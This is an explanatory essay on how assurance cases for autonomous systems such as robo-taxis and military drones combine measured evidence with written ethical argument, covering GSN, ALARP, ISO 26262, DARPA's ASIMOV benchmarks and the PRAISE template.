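# Qualitative ethical argument and quantitative metrics in the assurance of autonomous systems

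## What assurance is, and where ethics and measurement meet in it

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system has a stated property, usually safety. Before an aircraft or an offshore platform goes into service, someone has to give grounds for believing it is safe enough, and in many industries a regulator has to accept those grounds. Autonomous systems, which act without a person directing each move, have broadened the question. A city considering driverless taxis will ask whether they hit people, but it may also ask who bears the remaining risk, what the cars' cameras record of passers-by, and what will happen to the existing taxi drivers. Engineers tend to answer with measurements, while people who defend a system as ethically acceptable tend to give reasons, and there is no settled account of how the two should fit together.

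Regulators already ask for elements of both measurement and ethical judgment. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had by then reached 8,000 vehicles. Manufacturers will have to supply what Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) describes as "structured evidence" that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Crash rates can form part of that evidence, but whether a given rate is unreasonable is an ethical question that testing cannot settle.

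### The assurance case

Engineers usually present such evidence in an assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines one as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended, for a defined application in a defined environment. If the case is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

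Safety cases spread largely because of disasters and the growing complexity of systems. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen led the British offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. The automotive standard ISO 26262 requires a safety case because cars had come to contain many electronic parts from long chains of suppliers, and no single firm understood the whole system.

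An assurance case also shifts the burden of explanation to the developer, who starts from a goal and must argue that the particular system meets it in its particular setting. *Annexe 5* of the AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, contrasts this with an older style of governance, in which general standards specified how to build a system and someone checked it against a list afterwards. The guidance applies the assurance case method to fairness and responsibility as well as safety.

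Porter and colleagues go further and seek to assure overall ethical acceptability, using a reusable template called PRAISE. They regard safety as one part of ethics, since avoiding harm is an ethical concern. Safety engineers had been moving that way for some time. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) includes two ethical factors in an ordinary safety justification, the transfer of risk between groups and the trade-off between a machine's capability and its danger.

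### How Goal Structuring Notation works

Many engineers draw their assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The researchers borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of everyday argument emphasizes the warrant, which is what justifies inferring a claim from evidence.

Porter and colleagues use an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. In GSN, the company's case would begin with a *goal*, which despite its name is a claim: "the taxi service is acceptably safe". *Context* elements limit the claim to specific streets, a specific vehicle and specific weather conditions. A *strategy* explains how smaller claims support the top one, for instance "argue that the company has dealt with every hazard on the list".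 The sub-goals beneath it are claims about each hazard, such as "the taxi yields to pedestrians at crossings". The case's author keeps dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly, then attaches a *solution*, which is a reference to a test report or other record.

Two more elements record what the evidence does not cover. An *assumption* is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "the list contains all credible hazards". A *justification* explains why the author thinks a claim or strategy is appropriate. One kind of arrow shows what supports what, and another shows what belongs to the context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the claim tree is a simpler, related notation that serves much the same purpose with its own symbols.

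Measurements appear only at the bottom of such a diagram, as references attached to claims. Everything above them is asserted in words, including the claim that the sub-claims are together sufficient. The notation does not make these assertions true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges, and a well-structured diagram can contain a bad argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also criticizes GSN for offering limited guidance on judging whether the evidence is good or sufficient.

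The claims in the taxi company's case differ a good deal in the support they usually get.

| Claim | Usual support |
|---|---|
| The taxis yield to pedestrians at crossings | Simulation, track tests, counts from trial driving |
| Air near the station stays cleaner than before | Repeated readings of air quality |
| Wheelchair users get a comparable service | Trip records, plus reasons why these records make the right comparison |
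| The cameras do not intrude unduly on passers-by | Facts about what the company stores, plus reasons why that much is not undue |
| Displaced taxi drivers receive adequate compensation | Sums paid or retraining offered, plus reasons for calling them adequate |
| The remaining risks fall fairly on those who bear them | Reasons, worked out with the people affected |

The division roughly follows the one Porter and colleagues make. They ask for empirical evidence on how likely each benefit and hazard is, and again on whether it persists once the taxis are running. They call it an open methodological question how much a benefit matters to the people who receive it, and consultation might help to answer it. They leave to debate what makes a constraint on somebody's autonomy "undue", and they ask a group of specialists and affected people to reason their way to agreement on whether the overall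 distribution is fair. The change from measurement to argument often comes at an adverb or adjective. The company can collect figures, but somebody has to argue that they justify the word "unduly", "adequate" or "fairly". The same is true of "acceptably" in the top-level claim, though engineers are so used to that word that they may not notice it.

### Fact, score and threshold

People who argue about measuring ethics often have different activities in mind. Suppose the company's records show that wheelchair users wait eleven minutes on average for a taxi, and everybody else waits six. This is a measured fact that bears on an ethical claim. Anyone with the records can check it, and it stays true however fairness is defined.

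An analyst who divides six by eleven and enters 0.55 in a column headed "fairness" has scored an ethical property. The arithmetic is trivial, but a critic can contest the column heading, because another analyst might have compared refused trips, or the longest waits instead of the average ones, and produced a different score for the same service.

The city council then sets a threshold by requiring a taxi service to score at least 0.8 to obtain a licence. The council could not have chosen between 0.8 and 0.7 by studying waiting times further, because the choice determines how much inequality the city will accept.

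All three steps produce numbers, which is probably why they are so easily confused. But someone who distrusts fairness scores doesn't necessarily object to timing taxis. Few people would deny that ethical claims need data, but that doesn't prove they need scores. The threshold is awkward because it has to be set whether or not anyone has computed a score. A council that had never heard of fairness metrics would still have to decide whether a five-minute gap is tolerable.

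### Risk, and how little of it is little enough

The same three steps occur in safety engineering, although it seems to be the field best suited to numbers. ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, so a frequent scratch and a very rare explosion may both be small risks.

The word "combination" leaves some room for choice. Analysts often multiply probability by severity to get an expected harm. A possible accident that would kill one person and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 gives 0.01 expected deaths a year, and so does one that would kill ten people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The multiplication doesn't determine whether the two are equally bad, and adding injuries to deaths requires someone to choose how much an injury counts relative to a death.

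In British law, a risk is low enough when it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, explains this criterion in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The criterion goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects a measure once its costs exceed its benefits. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

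Most real cases are less clear-cut than the examples of the knees and the explosion. Where an industry has established good practice, HSE mostly expects firms to follow it. A new technology may have none, so the firm has to work from first principles and compare risk with sacrifice, sometimes by expressing both in money. How far cost may exceed benefit before the excess is "gross" depends on the size of the initial risk. HSE has no algorithm for deciding this and uses rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from a ratio of cost to benefit of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

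In the taxi example, an extra sensor costs £400,000 a year across the fleet and averts injuries valued at £100,000, a ratio of 4. The company may leave the sensor out if the risk to the public counts as low, but has to fit it if the risk counts as high. So even the most numerical version of ALARP depends on someone deciding whether the risk counts as low or high and, before that, what an injury is worth. HSE accepts that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument that a risk is ALARP.

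The car industry uses a different criterion. As Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk as unreasonable if people would not accept it in its setting according to "valid societal moral concepts". This makes safety depend partly on public morality, but the definition gives no method for finding out which moral concepts are valid. *Risk Management Core* (2023) requires developers to set acceptance criteria, or thresholds in the terms used above, that respect the moral concepts of the market where they sell.

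ISO 26262 is narrower than its definition of safety might suggest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A companion standard covers cases such as a taxi that fails to recognise a pedestrian even though all its components work as designed. Koopman and Widen observe that manufacturers tend to assess hazards one by one and deem the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle.

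Regulators of automated driving have filled part of the gap by using human drivers as a baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that a United Nations regulation and a European Union one both do this, but found it unclear how either would deal in practice with anything beyond net accident statistics. The global rules of 2026 also require an automated system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A related requirement, called positive risk balance, is that automated vehicles cause less total harm than human drivers do. A baseline like this is easier to test against than "societal moral concepts", but it is still a threshold that somebody chose.

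### Ways of fitting the two together

On 22 January 2021 the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York held a workshop for people from engineering, ethics and regulation. They discussed four questions: how to turn ethical principles into engineering practice, whether every development team should use the same core principles, how engineers should handle ethics under uncertainty, and whether an "ethical kitemark", a quality mark for conscientious teams, was a good idea. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's report on the workshop, *From Ethical Principles to the Ethically-Informed Engineering of Autonomous Systems*, there were many sets of high-level ethical principles for autonomous systems, but with some exceptions, practical guidance for the people who design and build them was not yet mature.

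A developer can bring ethical reasons and engineering measurements together in several ways. The first is to reduce the qualitative to the quantitative. The taxi company would then express privacy, fairness and consent as figures and treat them as it treats braking distance. The second is to reduce only part of it, for example by using waiting times as a fairness metric while leaving consent as a matter for discussion. The third is to run separate processes in parallel, with engineers testing the vehicles while an ethics panel deliberates. Neither group then has to put its findings in the other's terms, but someone still has to decide what to do if the tests go well and the panel objects.

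One worry about reducing an ethical argument to a number, even partly, is that readers will stop asking about the reasons behind the number. This is a prediction about how people behave, so evidence could count for or against it.

A fourth possibility is a single overall argument in words that uses measurements as evidence, as a case drawn in GSN already does. It differs from partial reduction because no figure replaces a claim. The figures of eleven and six minutes support a claim about fairness, which remains in the argument for readers to dispute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that an assurance case for robots and similar machines should show how formal, statistical, empirical and operational evidence jointly supports one bounded claim, and where uncertainty remains. The paper also cautions against pooling evidence without asking whether the items depend on each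 other. If the taxi company's simulator and its test track rely on the same faulty map, good results from both provide little more evidence than a good result from one.

Whether this fourth arrangement is the best of the lot depends on matters that its form cannot decide. Some people would measure ethical performance directly, some would argue for acceptability in words, and some would combine the two, and they part company on four questions:

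- Can a metric capture an ethical property such as fairness, or does it only ever capture something nearby?
- If the taxis cause less harm in total than human drivers, is that enough, even when some group is worse off than before?
- Does a number, once published, push aside the reasoning that ought to accompany it?
- Can anyone trust a written argument that has no numbers to hold it in check?

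## The case for measuring ethical performance

People who want to measure ethical performance directly often object that written assurances are hard to compare. If two drone makers both write that their aircraft takes appropriate care around civilians, a buyer can't tell which aircraft takes more. If each maker instead reported how often its drone refrained from marking a target while bystanders stood nearby, over the same 200 simulated flights, the buyer could compare the two figures. An outside laboratory could rerun the flights to check them, and repeating the test next year would show whether the updated software does worse.

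DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, found the case for measuring ethical performance persuasive enough to fund a programme on it. In its call for research proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA traces the debate about machine ethics back to Isaac Asimov in 1942 and observes that it has centred on qualitative discussion rather than independently verifiable quantities.

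Prose also makes it easy to leave trade-offs unstated. A taxi company can promise safety, punctuality and respect for pedestrians without saying what it will do when they conflict. A formula that combines all three must give each a weight, so a critic can calculate how many minutes of delay the company treats as equal to one broken wrist.

The last argument applies to machines that plan by calculation. Many automated vehicles choose a path by computing a numerical penalty for each candidate and taking the one with the lowest, so their designers can't avoid quantifying priorities. If nobody decides how much a cyclist's risk should count against a passenger's delay, the software will still apply an implicit weighting between them.

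### The "metric of evil"

The US Army funded an early attempt at this kind of measurement, a computer model called the Metric of Evil. Reed and Jones (2013) describe it in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*. The model, developed by a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville that included Reed, compares two courses of military action and identifies the less evil one, so that a commander can consider the result along with other factors. The team did not intend it to control robots, though Reed and Jones regard such software as a necessary step towards robots that can reason about morality.

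The team defined evil as harm that is intended or could be anticipated, including damage to infrastructure and violations of law. They listed 27 kinds of consequence, all of them countable: people killed, wounded or captured on each side, civilians left homeless or unemployed, cultural buildings destroyed, treaties violated and so on. For each kind, the user enters a high and a low estimate, a level of confidence, and whether the harm is intended or merely anticipated. The central equation is a weighted sum:

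E = Σ (n^D × m^F × w)

Here n is the amount of one kind of harm, m is a number representing intention, and w is the weight of that kind of harm relative to the others. The exponent D determines how quickly additional harms of the same kind lose significance, and F determines how much intention matters.

To find values for these parameters, the team gave historical case studies to 35 people. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers and Army civilians, and the rest were religious professionals or professors from outside the military. Each person compared the actions of different groups, such as the United States and the Taliban in Operation Enduring Freedom, on a five-point scale from much more evil to much less evil. The team then adjusted the parameters in small steps until the model's agreement with these ratings stopped rising.

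Agreement was better when the team allowed weights to fall to zero, and 24 of the 27 did. Non-combatant deaths received 90% of the total weight, non-combatants captured or missing received 7%, and enemies captured or missing received 3%. D settled at 0.5, so the model takes the square root of the number of victims and counts a hundred non-combatant deaths as ten times as evil as one.

In this version of the model, wounding a thousand civilians adds no evil. Presumably nobody on the team believed that. The result came from fitting the model to four case studies, in which the number of wounded may have added little to what the number of dead already predicted. Someone who favours measurement can fairly reply that anyone who reads the model's weights can see the defect, whereas a commander with the same blind spot might never reveal it.

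Reed and Jones report that the calibrated model compared favourably with the experts' average judgments and clearly outperformed random ones. This is a modest result for a formula tuned to expert ratings, and Reed and Jones acknowledge that four cases and 35 raters are too few to support strong generalisations. They also list more basic limits. The model only ranks pairs of actions, and the lesser of two evils may still be impermissible. Its rankings reflect the morality of whoever supplied the ratings. Some raters, especially those with a background in psychology or ethics, had trouble with the team's definition of evil, and some substituted their own, which makes the calibrated output hard to interpret. The model also ignores motives and political circumstances because they are hard to quantify.

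Reed and Jones are most concerned that the model gives no reasons. The team never meant the equations to represent ethical principles, so a user who works through the arithmetic by hand will not find an explanation. A sceptical commander would probably ignore the result. A credulous one might follow it without question, which Reed and Jones find especially worrying when lives depend on the decision.

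### What ASIMOV asks for

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is larger, and it tests machines instead of advising commanders. It is meant to produce a benchmark (a standard set of tests with a scoring method) for autonomous weapon systems. DARPA chose weapons because it considers them the most demanding case. The programme does not develop weapons or their control software.

The benchmark has to measure both the *ethical difficulty* of situations and the machine's *readiness*, or how well it performs ethically in them. Difficulty increases with complications such as poor communications, enemy deception, changes in the rules of engagement, or non-combatants close to a target. The agency modelled its Autonomy Readiness Levels on the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to grade how mature an invention is. A drone might reach level 5 for one ethical principle and level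 8 for another.

The call for proposals gives no formula for either quantity and leaves the scoring method to the bidders, but it specifies the steps leading to a score. Bidders start with the Defense Department's five principles for artificial intelligence (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), then divide each principle into key attributes and each attribute into values, actions and behaviours. "Responsible", for example, leads to "exercise care", and then to the claim that operators and systems exercised the care appropriate to the scenario. The lowest level consists of *observables*, which software can extract from a simulation, such as an estimate of collateral damage or the machine's ability to disengage. Some observables lie inside the machine's decision process, so the developer has to provide "test ports" that let testers see intermediate steps as well as the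 final decision.

DARPA also set numerical targets for the benchmarks themselves. *Coverage*, the share of test situations that a benchmark can score, has a target of 80% in the first 12-month phase and 95% in the second. *Repeatability* is the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level despite small changes to the situation, and its target rises from 68% to 95%. *Compactness* is greater when a benchmark achieves nearly the same coverage with fewer inputs, and DARPA left its target open. These are sensible requirements, but a benchmark can be highly repeatable and still measure something other than ethical conduct, which is the problem of construct validity.

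The programme covers a narrower set of values than the word "ethical" suggests. DARPA limits it to military doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards that people can enumerate, and treats adherence to the commander's intent as central. An advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications provides views from outside these military values. Even so, DARPA says on the programme's web page, *ASIMOV*, that it hopes the quantitative approach will have a broader impact on autonomous systems.

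In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reports that the University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

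One of the rules behind the benchmark may soon change. The call for proposals cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as one of the strict standards that such weapons must meet. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that in May 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for research, told a Senate subcommittee that the governance framework "absolutely needs updating". A weapon's readiness levels under the old directive might then mean little under a new one. But a laboratory with an automated benchmark could revise the scoring and rerun the tests, which is probably quicker than rewriting and reviewing a long written justification.

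### First results from the contractors

The most detailed scoring method to emerge from this work is a benchmark called REBAR (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). *REBAR* acknowledges DARPA funding, and Duality AI (2025), whose simulator the benchmark uses, announced that it was supporting Kitware's ASIMOV team. The benchmark divides the five principles into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. One observable is whether a drone detects a vehicle. The drone passes if it recognises the vehicle in at least half the camera frames where the vehicle is in view.

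REBAR assigns an ethical difficulty to each trial. In its vehicle detection example, a table converts the time of day, rain, fog and altitude into ratings from 10 to 100, and the trial's difficulty is the lowest of the four. Diller and colleagues chose this rule so that a success would never certify a drone for more than the trial had tested. The rule is cautious but has odd effects. For example, a flight in the thickest fog, eight hours from solar noon, rates only 10 if there is no rain.

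A drone that passes an observable receives the trial's difficulty rating as its score. The score for an attribute is the lowest score among the observables the drone passed, and a separate "confidence" figure is the share it passed. If an attribute has three observables rated 30, 50 and 80, a drone that passes all three scores 30, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest one, the 30 drops out, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to 67%. The two figures together track successes and failures independently, as Diller and colleagues intended, but a manufacturer who advertised only the score would benefit from the failure.

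Diller and colleagues used 215 simulated configurations to test a quadrotor drone that searched for military assets such as a mobile radar. The drone recognised civilians, enemy forces and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission. However, it was poor at holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even at low difficulty, and they concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

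A written claim that the drone distinguishes civilians from combatants would have been true but would have misled anyone who assumed that the drone acted on the distinction. Measurement exposed the problem because the testers scored recognition and restraint separately. A single average over all the attributes could easily have hidden it.

It is less clear whether the difficulty ratings measure anything ethical. DARPA wanted to assess ethical performance independently of technical performance, yet the example table is about how well a camera can see. Diller and colleagues also admit that developing the breakdown into observables takes a lot of expert labour, and that a simulation cannot test some relevant matters, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

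Saab's team, which includes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and holds an ASIMOV contract according to Saab, worked on a different problem, how to choose test scenarios well when realistic tests are expensive and the people affected may want different things. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistical models. One predicts measurable outcomes from a scenario, such as the cost and resilience of a plan for placing generating equipment on a power grid. The other learns from a stakeholder's choices between pairs to predict how much the stakeholder would value those outcomes. The software then selects the next scenario by looking for ones that would add the most information and ones that the stakeholder is predicted to prefer.

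The method found up to twice as many optimal test scenarios as the alternatives. It also adapted to stakeholders' priorities, finding expensive plans that served under-served areas well for a stakeholder who cared most about those areas, and cheap plans that served those areas poorly for one who cared about cost.

In the main experiments, however, the stakeholder was a language model, GPT-4o, instructed in writing what to prefer. For the power grid, the instructions put service to under-served areas first and cost second. Parashar and colleagues checked the results with their own formula, which subtracted half the cost score from the score for under-served areas, a weighting they chose themselves. They take no position on whether any ethical criterion is correct, and they warn that a language model's judgments may be sensitive to how its instructions are worded. The experiments usefully show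 that software can search efficiently once somebody has supplied the priorities, but they provide little evidence about what real stakeholders would choose.

### Risk management for vehicles

Public discussion of ethics in automated driving has often centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In the automotive version, a car must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, accepts that such cases help to probe intuitions and expose flaws in a proposed strategy. For instance, a car that always minimised total harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, which seems to penalise the rider unfairly for wearing it.

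Real driving has more than two options and almost no certain outcomes. Goodall asks whether a car should change lanes when its system estimates a 90% probability that it has detected a pedestrian, a 70% probability that she will step into the road, and a 98% probability that its blind spot is clear. Suppose, for simplicity, that staying in the lane causes a collision if the pedestrian is there and steps out, and that changing lanes causes one if the blind spot is occupied. The collision probabilities are then 63% and 2%. Changing lanes is better unless hitting the other vehicle is more than about 31 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian, a comparison of harms that sensor data cannot settle.

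Goodall also argues that ethical choices are part of ordinary driving. A car shifts small risks from one person to another when it changes its distance from a pedestrian or its position in the lane. Drivers do this by instinct, but software repeats the same choice over millions of miles, so small imbalances in risk lead to crashes. He therefore recommends risk management, in which the car adds up the expected harms of each action and compares the totals.

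His illustration comes from a Google patent. A car waits behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and it could move left to see better. The patent lists what might go wrong:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle approaching from behind hits the car | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
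| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The first six penalties add up to 8, so if the car has planned a right turn, the turn outweighs all six combined. The table also makes hitting a pedestrian 2,000 times as bad as spoiling the turn, which is a smaller ratio than it may sound. The US Department of Transportation recommended a value of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. At those values, if the collision is fatal, the spoiled turn is equivalent to $4,700, or roughly 350 hours of somebody's time. Goodall notes that the patent's magnitudes are only examples, so this is not a criticism of any real car, but it shows how quickly an outsider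 can examine priorities once someone has written them down as numbers.

Goodall considers this transparency one of the method's main advantages. After a crash, investigators could trace the car's calculations and adjust the magnitudes. Another advantage is that the method always recommends some action, whereas the rules in a rule-based car may conflict. Under a strict ranking of rules that gives absolute priority to avoiding other vehicles, a car might also accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, when braking would have led to a much milder one.

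Goodall is also clear about the drawbacks. A car between a large truck and a small car can reduce total harm by keeping closer to the small car, but this transfers risk to the small car's driver without anyone's consent. If automated cars leave more room behind heavy vehicles, crashes may fall disproportionately on small, cheap cars and on the poorer people who tend to own them. Society also does not value a life at a constant rate. People spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than the official value of a statistical life would justify. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This would still be a calculation, and someone would have to choose how the value rises with the risk.

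### Whose risk the planner counts

Later researchers built ethical principles into the planning software. Geisslinger and colleagues published a trajectory planner in 2023. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes it as minimising risk according to four ethical principles, with the aim of distributing risk fairly among road users. Critics replied that the planner took some of the principles out of context and that the principles could conflict in certain scenarios.

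Tolksdorf and colleagues instead object that the 2023 planner estimates risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective. The risk of a collision can differ greatly between the parties, since a cyclist will suffer far more than the people in the car. The parties may also have different information. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot can detect that driver without being seen.

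They define three costs. The *egoistic* cost adds up the risks to the automated vehicle over its planning horizon and averages them over the other road users present. The *altruistic* cost does the same with the risks to those others, as the vehicle estimates them. The *collective* cost is the average of the two:

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The planner minimises one of these costs while also trying to make progress. The researchers ran it on 683 simulated scenarios involving T-junctions, merging and highway driving, with three levels of uncertainty about how well others could predict the vehicle's movements. At one junction, the egoistic vehicle turned left before another car arrived, while the altruistic and collective ones waited for the car to pass. When merging, the collective vehicle took a narrow gap if others could easily predict its path and waited for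 a wider one if they could not.

Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the automated vehicle's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. Purely altruistic planning had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the vehicle itself. These findings support the claim that it matters whose risk a planner counts. They are weaker evidence that collective planning is best, because the measure of overall risk was the collective cost, which that planner was designed to minimise. The other vehicles in the simulation also didn't react to the automated one, and the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand.

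Dividing by two is an ethical decision as well as an averaging step, because it gives the vehicle's own risk the same weight as the average risk to everyone else. The researchers could have chosen a different ratio.

### Two manoeuvres and one weight

The choice between two manoeuvres can depend on such a ratio. Suppose a robo-taxi is near three other road users. Manoeuvre A gives them expected harms of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, while manoeuvre B gives each of them 0.04. A has the lower total harm (0.10 against 0.12), but B is better for whoever is worst off, whose expected harm is 0.04 rather than 0.08.

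A designer who cares about both can combine them:

cost = w × sum + (1 − w) × maximum

When w = 1, only the total matters, and when w = 0, only the worst-off person does. The cost of A is 0.08 + 0.02w and the cost of B is 0.04 + 0.08w. They are equal when 0.04 = 0.06w, or w = 2/3.

| w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Taxi chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.080 | B |
| 2/3 | 0.093 | 0.093 | Either |
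| 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.104 | A |

One objection is that measurement cannot determine w. Better sensors would improve the estimates of 0.08 and 0.01, and crash data would improve the estimates of injury, but neither would show how much extra total harm is worth accepting to protect the person most at risk. That is still an ethical question, although expressing it as a coefficient may make it look like a technical setting.

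The weights can be computed from data, but a person still has to decide how much each metric matters. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose computing them for military simulations that generate far too many scenarios for a human to judge each one. They assume that someone has already found acceptable metrics, and they weight each one by how informative it is. If casualties are high in every scenario, they reason, casualties do little to distinguish the options and should get less weight. That makes sense for choosing among the options, but it would be perverse as an account of what matters morally, and Akay and colleagues do not offer it as one. They concede that informativeness differs from subjective importance, and they assume that the decision-maker has already built importance into the scale of each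 metric, where it is harder to see than in an explicit weight.

The paper also unintentionally shows an advantage of using formulas. It says a metric should not get a high weight if its variance is similar under every course of action. But its first formula makes the weight proportional to entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal. With two courses of action, a metric with equal variances has an entropy of 1, and one with variances in a ratio of nine to one has an entropy of 0.47. If these are the only two metrics, the first gets 68% of the weight, the opposite of what the text recommends. A reader can find this mistake with a calculator, but would have had more trouble finding it in a page of prose.

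Defenders of measurement can answer the objection about w by granting that it is a value judgment and pointing out that a taxi company without a formula makes the same judgment anyway, in the habits of its engineers or the wording of a policy, where nobody can check it. Once w is explicit, a city council can object that 0.8 is too high. Its members don't have to agree on a figure to choose manoeuvre B in this case, because any value below 2/3, whether 0.6 or 0.1, leads to that choice.

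The reply is good, but it assumes that outsiders can see w and that somebody chose it for a reason. The Metric of Evil's designers locked their weights so that users could not change them. Goodall allows that engineers might adjust magnitudes until the car's driving seems reasonable and predictable. Even if they published the exact value of a w set this way, the council would have no reasoning behind it to dispute.

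## The case for arguing ethical acceptability in words

If a company gives a factor a weight of 0.8, a council that disagrees will want to know why. People who favour written argument as the main method of ethical assurance think this question comes before any measurement. On their view, "acceptable" means "acceptable to these people, in this place", and a developer can call a system acceptable only after giving those people reasons and letting them respond.

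The same machine can affect two cities differently. Two councils could license identical robo-taxis and record identical crash rates. In one city the taxis replace private cars. In the other they draw passengers away from a bus route until it closes, and residents who can't afford taxis lose their transport to the hospital. A metric designed before anyone had spoken to these residents would probably omit the bus closure, which they would bring up at the first meeting.

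An overall benefit also doesn't resolve an individual's complaint. A taxi driver who loses his livelihood may accept every figure showing that the city is better off and still want to know why he in particular should bear the loss. The company can offer him a reason, and perhaps some money, but more precise figures would not help.

Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about medicine in *Ethics in conversation*. They imagine a diagnostic system that works perfectly and is cost-effective, explainable and unbiased. They think it would still be an open question whether hospitals should deploy it, because a machine that makes or influences decisions changes the dynamics of care. Even with more metrics, such as one for accountability, someone would still have to argue that the list was complete and that a good score on one metric made up for a bad score on another.

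Data still have a role in this view, as evidence for claims that other people can challenge. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that trust requires people to be able to actively check one another's claims. Disclosure alone doesn't make this possible, since a company can release more documents than its critics can work through. A structured argument at least helps critics see which step to dispute.

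### The claim at the top of PRAISE

PRAISE, a template by Porter and colleagues, is an ambitious attempt to argue ethical acceptability in words. Its top claim is that using a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context. They define this to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

The word "reasonably" matters because anyone can object to anything, and Porter and colleagues do not require that there be no objections at all. The owner of the station car park may oppose the robo-taxis because he will sell fewer parking spaces, but that doesn't show that everybody else should give up the taxis for his sake. The definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly from T. M. Scanlon, in whose version people pursue their own interests but also want to reach terms that others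 with the same attitude could not reject. The standard is stricter than a majority vote or a favourable total, because one group with a reasonable objection is enough to defeat the claim.

Porter and colleagues make the claim about *use* because it covers the other stages. A company cannot use a system acceptably if it developed the system unethically, and a well-designed system can still be misused.

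Below the top claim, the argument follows four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. The justice argument sits directly under the top claim and draws on the arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy. Transparency supports the argument by making the company's decisions and the machine's workings visible enough for others to judge the rest. A team filling in the template would start with the benefits and reach justice last.

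### Benefits, harms and constraints

For the robo-taxi, the team first lists who might benefit: passengers, pedestrians and residents, the workers who build and run the taxis, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each benefit to each group, the team must then support the claims that it has classified the benefit correctly (as financial or environmental, for example) and established the benefit's likelihood and impact (how much it matters to that group). It must also show that the benefit will last as long as the service does.

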